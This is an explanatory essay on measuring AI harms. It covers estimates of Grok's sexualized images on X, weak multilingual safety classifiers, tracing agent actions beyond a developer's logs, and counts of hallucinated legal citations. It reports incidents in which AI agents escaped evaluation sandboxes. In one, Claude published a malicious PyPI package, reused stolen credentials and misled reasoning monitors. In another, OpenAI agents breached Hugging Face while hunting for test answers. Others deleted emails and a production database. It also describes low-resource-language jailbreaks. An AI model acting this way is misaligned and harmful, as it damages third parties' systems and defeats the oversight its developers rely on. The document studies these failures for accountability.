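The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, produced the figure of 3 million in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). It estimated that Grok made 4.6 million images from December 29 to January 8 and drew a random sample of 20,000. An AI tool labeled 12,995 of these, or 65 percent, as sexualized, which scales up to 3,002,712 images, or about 190 a minute. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to 23,338.

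An image counted as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

Outsiders can't be sure of the total, because only X knows how many images Grok posted. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8. They took this total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. CCDH's total is about 5 percent higher and covers two more days, so the two figures are consistent. Their agreement is reassuring unless both came from the same collection of posts, in which case they would share any gaps.

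### Four estimates side by side

Two other counts came out earlier in January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used a Google Gemini model to classify each person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, gives a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, who studies social media and deepfakes.

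The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then manually checked a selection.

| Count | Period | Images examined | Category | Share | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | One day of Grok's posts | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | 85% | 6,700 an hour |
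| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |

The shares range from 41 to 85 percent, partly because they measure different things. In Bouchaud's collection, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire presented as women, so about 43 percent of all the images showed a woman dressed that way, close to the 41 percent in the Times.

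If women made up the same 81 percent of CCDH's 3 million images, about 2.4 million showed women, which roughly halves the gap with the Times's 1.8 million. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what each group counted. CCDH counted all swimwear, while Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative.

Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour were 85 percent of Grok's output, Grok posted about 190,000 images that day. The Times's total averages about 490,000 a day. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, another printing of the same article, puts the peak at nearly 600,000. Grok may have posted unusually few images on January 5 and 6, or Oh may have counted fewer than half of them.

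Some early counts were far lower. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on December 31 the detection company Copyleaks saw about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute, and that another researcher had cataloged almost 500 cases. Copyleaks called its figure conservative. It counted only the images in the stream it was watching, so its figure was useful as an early warning but not as an estimate of the total.

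### Sampling error is the smallest problem

With 20,000 random images, sampling error affects the estimate much less than other choices in the method do. The 95 percent confidence interval around CCDH's 65 percent extends less than one percentage point either way, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million images.

| Change to CCDH's estimate | Sexualized images in 11 days |
|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
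| Classifier errors consistent with an F1 score of 95% | 2.7 to 3.3 million |
| Women only, using Bouchaud's 81% | 2.4 million |
| Women only, using the Times's 41% of all images | 1.9 million |
| Any 11 days at the volume before the surge | 0.25 million |

The last row shows how much the choice of period matters. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, or about 35,000 a day, and the row is based on the assumption that 65 percent of them were sexualized. Over the next nine days the number of images rose 14-fold, to about 490,000 a day. Prevalence alone would not have shown most of that increase, because a feed that is 65 percent sexualized has the same prevalence at either volume.

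#### What an F1 score leaves open

CCDH reports that its tool had an F1 score of 95 percent. A reader might take this to mean that the estimate is within 5 percent of the truth, but F1 doesn't show whether a classifier counts too many images or too few. It combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To get the true share, an investigator has to multiply the flagged share by precision and divide it by recall. Each of these three invented classifiers has an F1 score of 95 percent and flags 65 percent of the images:

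| Precision | Recall | True share | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 100% | 59% | 2.7 million |
| 95% | 95% | 65% | 3.0 million |
| 100% | 90.5% | 72% | 3.3 million |

In the middle row, the false alarms and the missed images cancel out. In the other two rows, the estimate is off by about 300,000 images, ten times the sampling margin. Precision also depends on how common sexualized images are in the test set, so a score from a different mix of images might not apply to Grok's feed. An investigator would want separate figures for precision and recall, measured on a random sample of that feed.

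Small manual checks can't establish the proportions precisely either. Bouchaud reports that examining 100 images confirmed the proportions in *Grok Unleashed*, but a random 100 images could easily have contained 53 in minimal attire even if the true share were 45 or 60 percent.

### The figure for children

The estimate of 23,000 images of apparent children rests on only 101 images, so its sampling interval is wider, about 19,000 to 28,000. But here too, errors from the method could matter more than sampling error. CCDH used an AI-assisted process to find possible cases, and then people confirmed that the person shown was clearly under 18. That check removed false alarms but could not recover images the AI had missed. If the AI missed a quarter of the qualifying images, the estimate should be about 31,000. Requiring that the person be "clearly" under 18 probably also excluded many older teenagers.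 On the other hand, some of the people who looked like children may have been adults.

Bouchaud found a much lower rate. Gemini classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. A manual check found that 30 of these showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15 percent of the sample, compared with 0.5 percent in CCDH's. At that rate, there would be about 7,000 such images among the 4.6 million. The gap between the two rates is too large to be sampling error. Part of it may be because CCDH also counted boys and sexual poses, and part because the samples covered different periods.

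The date of collection also matters, because X and its users delete posts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. Someone who first examined the same 20,000 posts that day would have found about 29 of the 101 images and estimated fewer than 7,000 in total. Anyone who wants to count harmful posts on a public feed should therefore start saving posts as soon as they suspect a problem.

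### What nobody counted

None of the four studies estimated how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether the person shown had agreed, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether the user had started from a photo at all.

There is good evidence that the lack of consent was widespread. Several women told Bloomberg that strangers had used Grok on their photos and that objecting made no difference. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, almost all of them replies. In 97.5 percent of the replies, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. But this figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions, and the author of a post isn't always the person in the photo.

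A researcher could get closer to an answer by taking 1,000 sexualized images at random and opening the thread around each one. They would record who posted the photo, who appeared in it and who asked for the change. If the thread was gone, only X might be able to supply those details.

The number of people depicted is also unknown. A student who spoke to Bloomberg found that two strangers had each made a sexualized image from the same photo of her, so she appeared in at least two. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. CCDH's estimated 3 million images would depict 1.5 million people at two images per person, or about 270,000 at 11 per person. Neither ratio is a reliable guide to Grok, where people could make an image of anyone who had posted a photo.

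All four counts also cover only Grok's public account. X's January restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app or website, where users make images in private. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that fights child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* cites reporting by Wired that material from the website was even worse than what appeared on X. Wired could see some of this material only because Google had indexed it, and nobody outside the company can draw a random sample of the rest.

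### How the estimates changed in retelling

CCDH said it had not assessed consent, but others soon described the images in its estimate as "non-consensual". OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, applies the term to all 3 million images. Conger and colleagues also refer to a "burst of nonconsensual images", although their models classified only whether an image showed a woman and was sexual.

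Descriptions of Oh's count changed in the same way. Bloomberg first described the 6,700 images an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying. Twelve days later, its article *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that people had used Grok thousands of times an hour to "non-consensually de-clothe" others.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which changes CCDH's figure for children in two ways. It presents an estimate as a minimum, even though sampling error alone could put the true number at 19,000. It also replaces CCDH's category with a narrower one that has a legal meaning. CCDH counted apparent children in swimwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material. "At least" would be easier to defend for the whole episode, because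 the estimate leaves out the app, the website and everything after January 8, but CCDH did not estimate that larger number.

Other retellings altered the population, the period or the method:

- AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes the 3 million as images of women and children, but CCDH included men. CCDH's own title may have encouraged the mistake.
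- Heise's *Analyses* gives a range of 1.8 to 3 million "deepfakes", as if the Times and CCDH had found the lower and upper limits of the same quantity.
- *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, leaves out the 11-day period and cites the figure in a passage about sexually explicit images, a category that would exclude ordinary swimwear.
- South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson who called the sample "manually reviewed". CCDH's own page describes the analysis as AI-assisted and mentions manual review only for the images of children.

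Even an accurate quotation can be ambiguous. Bloomberg reported that the other top five websites for such images "averaged 79" an hour. Heise took this as their combined total and reported that Grok produced almost 100 times as many. If each site averaged 79, the five together produced 395 an hour, and Grok produced 17 times as many.

From December 29 to January 8, Grok's X account posted an estimated 3 million photorealistic images that CCDH classed as sexualized, a category that includes people in swimwear.

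### Getting the data

Grok's images were public but difficult to collect in bulk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data to study risks to society. In June 2025, half a year before the surge, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to study tools that undress people in photos. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X refused, saying the application had failed to show a link to the risks the law covers. X had sent many other applicants the same wording.

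The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report that €40 million of this was for failures over researchers' access to data. They add that X cited confidentiality while selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access and to change its terms so that they no longer forbid these researchers to scrape (automatically copy) public posts, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan on July 16, 2026, and gave X six months to carry it out. A board that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient.

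Official access may still produce a biased sample. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed during two elections, then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools. Meta's tool excluded 49 percent of the Instagram posts because the accounts had too few followers. Within weeks, 18 to 23 percent of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they broke the platform's rules.

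Grok's own posts all come from one large account, so a follower threshold would not exclude them. It could exclude the original photos, which a researcher needs to study consent, because ordinary users posted many of them. A tool that omits deleted posts would also miss many of the worst images.

Researchers who scrape posts without permission risk a lawsuit. X sued CCDH in 2023 over its reports about hate speech on the platform, claiming breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. In a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Nayar and a co-author argue that X meant to punish CCDH for its criticism. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024), and X appealed.

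The appeals judges appeared skeptical of X's case at a hearing in fall 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the claim for damages, and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Even so, CCDH had been in court for three years by then, and a smaller group might not risk a similar lawsuit.

### What regulators had established by late 2026

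Regulators can demand records that outsiders cannot collect. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. Ofcom explained in an early update that companies must answer its requests for information accurately and completely or risk a fine. X's records could include the exact number of images, the prompts, the original photos, and posts that are no longer public.

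Ofcom also planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such tests can show how readily Grok makes a forbidden image when asked, which counts of posted images don't measure because they leave out requests that Grok refused. But the tests can't show how many images the public made, and Grok's behavior may have changed since early January.

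In the October 14 update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom reported that it had narrowed the investigation to X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It set aside X's separate duties to protect children from harmful content, without ruling on them.

Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified adult age could reach pornography behind X's age gates. X corrected this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on the illegal images and had not issued even a provisional decision. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

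The European Commission had not decided its own Grok case by December 3, when Vergnolle's article appeared. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports so far.

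## Why harm in other languages is undercounted

A classifier that judges conversations needs to understand the language they are written in, unlike one that counts Grok's images. Developers train most conversation classifiers mainly on English.

Three things can go wrong together in a language with little training data. The model may misbehave more often, the classifier may miss more of the bad replies, and fewer users may report them or reach someone who can read the complaint. The number of cases a company sees is the product of these factors, so poor detection can cancel out a higher failure rate. Here are two invented languages with a million conversations each, ignoring false alarms:

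| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Classifier's recall | 90% | 45% |
| Conversations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Share of harmful conversations that users report | 2% | 1% |
| Reports | 20 | 20 |

A and B have the same number of flags and reports, but B has twice as many harmful conversations. Estimates based on a single recall figure for both would not show this difference. If the developer measured recall on 90 known cases in A and 10 in B, it would get 85.5 percent. Dividing the 1,800 total flags by this recall gives about 2,100 harmful conversations instead of 3,000. For B alone, the same method gives about 1,050 instead of 2,000.

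### What classifiers miss

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on hate speech in 11 languages. The table shows how much implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or profanity) two of the stronger systems caught.

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 99% |
| Spanish | 91% | 96% |
| Polish | 81% | 97% |
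| Mandarin | 76% | 94% |
| Arabic | 37% | 84% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23% | 60% |

PolyGuard caught more partly because it flagged so much, including 57 to 69 percent of harmless statements that resembled hate. Its false-positive rate was highest in Arabic. An investigator would therefore need the false-positive and false-negative rates for each language to correct a flag rate.

A larger model may not solve the problem. Qwen3Guard-8B was much better than the smaller version at telling hateful statements from harmless ones in nine of the languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in romanized Hindi.

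These figures come from about 140 hateful statements per language, so PolyGuard's 60 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Both systems are designed to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes competing systems.

Classifiers can also miss more harmful text when a language is written in Latin letters instead of its usual script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bangla script, in Bangla mixed with another language, and in Bangla written in Latin letters. PolyGuard labeled 33 percent of them safe in Bangla script, 35 percent when mixed and 60 percent when romanized. For six general-purpose language models, the averages were 47, 49 and 63 percent. Software produced the mixed and romanized versions, so the rates could differ for messages that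 people wrote themselves.

Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier on all three forms, and it let through at most 1 percent of the unsafe prompts in each. This suggests suitable training data can fix much of the problem. But most of the safe examples came from product reviews, which may have made them easy to tell apart from the unsafe ones.

Dialects can cause errors even in English. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Such classifiers would overcount harm.

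Some developers report more even results. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that scores consistently well across languages. But such results depend on the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual benchmark, consists of data translated from English, so it may not resemble what people type.

### Language models as judges

Larger language models that grade replies have similar problems. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages. The mean Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was only about 0.3, and it was even lower in languages with little training data.

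A model can know a language well and still be a poor judge in it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model Tiny-Aya ranked first on a test of knowledge in Korean but last at judging safety in Korean.

LLM judges do better on simple questions. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to decide whether replies in ten languages were safe. Two people checked 300 of its labels and agreed with 93 to 97 percent of them, but they checked only 30 per language, and the team relied on Google Translate for most of the languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a violent request, but poorly on cultural sensitivity.

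Few researchers have studied these judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that 650 papers in an archive of language-processing research mentioned such judges. Only 33 of them used the judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of those 33 relied on a single judge.

### Whether models misbehave more

In late 2023, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards with 79 percent of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data. Newer results are much better but vary by model.

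*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores, rounded to two decimals, in English and across all four languages it tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

Models sometimes fail most often in English. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 combinations of model and settings, and 22 of them failed most often in English, including all 16 that used Grok. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22 percent of harmful requests in English and 12 percent in Bengali. Misunderstood requests explain little of this gap, since correcting for them changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point.

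Other tests still find more failures outside English:

- *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models that take spoken requests. They gave unsafe responses to 5.1 percent of requests in English and 10 percent in other languages, mostly because of the open models. One open model, Voxtral, reached 28 percent in Spanish and French, which have plenty of training data.
- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but 35 in 375 across five other languages. Another model labeled the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba.
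- *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language. With only 14 prompts per language, the true rate for Igala could be anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent.

All of these tests used harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user gets a wrong painkiller dose or too much flattery. Those rates may vary by language too. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude defers more to users in Arabic and, in Indonesian, carries out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. An investigator should therefore measure a separate baseline rate for each language.

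Published averages can hide differences between languages. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested harmful requests in seven languages and reported one combined rate of 94.67 percent harmless replies through the API. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate could be 94.67 percent in all seven, or 97 percent in six and about 81 percent in the seventh. Results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, differed little across the same languages, so a gap that large may be unlikely, but it would be consistent with the combined rate.

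### Clio's accuracy by language

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations, on about 1,300 artificial chats in each of 15 languages. The share of chats it assigned to the right subject ranged from 92.7 percent in Georgian to 95.4 percent in English.

These results are encouraging for counting what people talk about, but they probably overstate how well Clio would handle real conversations. Claude wrote the artificial chats, and Claude models also summarized and sorted them. Real users make spelling mistakes, switch languages mid-sentence and use slang, which Tamkin and colleagues say Clio may misread. The 15 languages did not include Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba.

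The test also covered only harmless subjects. Clio was less accurate on harmful ones, and Tamkin and colleagues did not break that result down by language. Recognizing that a chat is about medication is also much easier than noticing that the dose is wrong.

Clio discards clusters below a minimum size, so it is more likely to miss faults in small languages, where a fault may affect too few conversations to reach that minimum.

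Clio did help reveal a language-related gap in Anthropic's other safety tools. The company's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.

### Translating first

A developer could translate every conversation into English, then use one well-tested classifier and one team of reviewers. This is cheap and works reasonably well for simple questions, such as whether the model refused.

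Translation is less reliable when the harm depends on the wording. In Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, people often describe depression or anxiety as *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". A classifier applied to the literal English translation may miss the distress. Translation may also turn a slur into a neutral name for a group, or a word that a group uses affectionately about itself into an insult. If the text is romanized, the software may also fail to recognize the language.

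*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by building a safety test directly from local AI regulations in 13 language settings. But language models supplied the labels, and speakers of each language agreed with those labels only 81.6 percent of the time on average.

People can also disagree about what counts as harmful, even when the translation is good. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, native French speakers labeled 55 percent of the supposedly harmless French statements hateful. Judging the painkiller fault raises a similar problem, because the maximum dose on the label can differ between countries. A pharmacist in one country might mark a reply wrong even though it is correct in the user's country.

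### Sampling by language and what it costs

The remedy is to stratify the sample by language as well as by classifier score, and to oversample the small language strata. Romanized text should have its own stratum if there is enough of it. The readers should be native speakers who know the subject and the country.

Suppose the 200,000 replies about the painkiller's dose were in four languages, and the developer can pay pharmacists to read 2,000 of them. The table compares a sample drawn in proportion to each language's traffic with one that favors the languages with fewer replies. The margins of error are for 95 percent confidence.

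| Language | Replies | Truly wrong | Read in proportion | Margin (points) | Read with small languages favored | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 160,000 | 4.5% | 1,600 | ±1.0 | 800 | ±1.4 |
| Spanish | 30,000 | 5% | 300 | ±2.5 | 400 | ±2.1 |
| Bangla | 8,000 | 12% | 80 | ±7.1 | 400 | ±3.2 |
| Swahili | 2,000 | 17% | 20 | ±16.5 | 400 | ±3.7 |

The proportional sample would contain three or four wrong replies in Swahili, too few to show how bad the problem was. The second sample would contain about 68, but the margin of error for the overall rate of 5 percent would grow from about 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. Without weighting by each language's share of traffic, the second sample would give an overall rate of 8.6 percent.

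Suppose a pharmacist charges $2 to read a reply in English, $3 in Spanish, $4 in Bangla and $5 in Swahili. The proportional sample would cost $4,520 and the second $6,400. Reading all 1,600 English replies and 400 in each of the other languages would cost $8,000, and no margin of error would widen.

The developer can then run its classifier on the wrong replies that the pharmacists found and publish the classifier's recall for each language. With 68 cases in Swahili, a recall of 45 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the developer could distinguish it from 90 percent but not from 55 percent.

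Detecting smaller differences takes many more cases. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier normally misses 10 percent of cases, a developer needs about 200 cases per language to reliably detect a language where it misses 20 percent, and about 800 to detect one where it misses 15 percent. Finding 200 wrong replies in Swahili would mean reading nearly 1,200 of the 2,000 replies, which would cost about $5,900.

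With fewer cases, chance alone can make some languages look neglected. If a classifier's true miss rate were 10 percent in each of ten languages, and the developer tested 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured miss rates would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting each language's threshold for passing cases from a classifier to a person separately, and budgeting human review by language. It also warns that software identifies low-resource languages less reliably, so some conversations will end up in the wrong stratum.

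Some languages will have too few conversations to measure, or no qualified reader. If only 40 replies were in Yoruba and the developer could not find a pharmacist who reads it, the published table should list Yoruba as "not measured". Leaving the row out, or filling it with the recall for English, would make readers think someone had checked the Yoruba replies.

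## Following outputs that left the developer's platform

A developer can't see what happens to a reply after it leaves its servers, even if it can read every conversation. Suppose the log shows that the faulty model sent a wrong painkiller dose to a pharmacy chain's app. The log doesn't show whether the app displayed the reply, blocked it or saved it to a help page that thousands of people read. To find out, an investigator needs the chain's records and an identifier that appears in both those records and the log.

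### Who holds the next record

| Route | Who may have records | What could link them to the developer's log | Where the trail often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business's app, built on the API | The business | Request ID, customer ID | The business edited the reply or kept no log |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company and its customer | Cloud account, request ID | The developer never held the text |
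| An agent working in email, code or shops | The email service, code host or shop | Account, credential, order number, agent signature | The action looks like the user's own |
| A shared chat link | The developer | The link's address | A reader copies the text |
| Copied text or images | The person who posted them and the site | Watermark, metadata, content hash | Someone edits the copy |
| An open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Usually nothing | The developer has no log |

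A request ID is a code that the API attaches to each reply. If a pharmacy using the API saved these codes, it and the developer can match a wrong reply to the person who saw it. The customer ID shows only which business sent the request, so a developer that counted affected API "users" might count a pharmacy with two million customers as one user. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer has no copy of the reply.

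Agents are harder to trace because they act through their users' accounts. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that deleted hundreds of emails while its user tried to stop it. That user knew what had happened, but someone who noticed the missing emails a month later might assume they had deleted the emails themselves by mistake, and the email service's log might not show that an agent did it.

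Some agents identify themselves. A programming agent may add a line with its name to each code change, though users can often turn this off. Some browsing agents sign their requests with a cryptographic signature that websites can check, but the signature shows only which agent visited the site, not which conversation led to the visit.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no records of use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an example. After an attack in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, analyzed the attacker's logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own servers, so none of the attacker's data left the company. If GLM-5.2 had made a harmful mistake, Z.ai would have had no record of it. Download counts are a poor substitute for logs, since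 one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million users.

### Tracing agents through other companies' systems

Two well-documented cases came to light in July 2026. Both began in security tests rather than public use, but the developers still had to work out what their models had done on other people's computers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get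 further into the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and initially reported three incidents, involving six runs and unauthorized access to three organizations. Those three organizations do not include everyone whose system ran the package. The two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, so counting their complaints would have found no incidents.

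Anthropic later found that its first search had missed some transcripts with internet access, including one from January that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. That search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. But separate monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. A similar mistake could hide other cases.

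In the other case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from logs on a rented code sandbox where the models had run programs. Most of these actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Reporting 17,600 harmful acts would therefore exaggerate the damage, although the failed attempts helped the models find a way in.

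Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but initially could not tell which model was responsible, or even whether it was open-weight. OpenAI had evidence that its agents had escaped but did not know they had caused this attack. Stolen credentials linked the two sets of records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

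The law firm Lowenstein Sandler estimates that about ten days passed between the agents' escape and this discovery. In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, it advises organizations to check in advance that they can use their logs to reconstruct an agent's actions from prompt to outcome and to distinguish those actions from a person's.

Here too, the numbers grew as the investigation continued. OpenAI (2026) added four accounts on four other services, plus a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. In August, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR had counted about 700 agents, where earlier reports had suggested one or two.

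An agent sometimes destroys the records that would show what it did. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage at a company whose software manages rentals. The company reconstructed lost reservations from card payments, calendar invitations and emails. An investigator could use the same outside records to count the customers who lost a booking.

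### False citations in court filings

When a chatbot invents a court case and someone cites it in a legal filing, a judge may describe the mistake in a public decision. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects these decisions from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The database had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and 2,334 by November 23.

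The database normally includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material an AI had invented. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. The database therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer removed before filing, or that a judge ignored. It also covers the United States better than most countries because American court records are easier to get.

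The count depends on which cases are included. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The count also depends on whether the unit is a case or an error. *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American example, is one entry in Charlotin's database, but it lists 10 fabricated citations, 7 misrepresented cases and a false quotation. Many entries don't identify the AI tool, so a developer could not use the database to count its own model's mistakes. Of five entries dated April to June 2023, two list ChatGPT and three list no tool.

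Even the person who filed a citation may not know which model produced it. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. Someone who copies such an answer has no chatbot conversation to show an investigator.

#### Why the count doesn't measure model errors

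A faulty draft has to pass several stages before it appears in the database. Suppose people use a chatbot to draft 100,000 filings, and 5,000 of the drafts contain a fake citation. Users catch 3,000 before filing. Opponents or judges notice 600 of the other 2,000, judges discuss 300 of those 600 in a decision, and 240 end up in the database. Each entry then represents about 21 faulty drafts. As with user reports, the count depends on how many mistakes people notice, so it can hold steady while the model improves if people notice a larger share of its mistakes.

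In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured the models and the filings separately. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The share fell to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. Meanwhile, the number of filings known to contain fake citations grew every year. More people were using these models, and newer models put more citations in each document.

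The database's growth has slowed recently. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count of 117 can't be compared with these, because the quarter wasn't over and new decisions take time to find. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the slowdown, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often can't afford the databases needed to check a citation.

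#### Checking the documents directly

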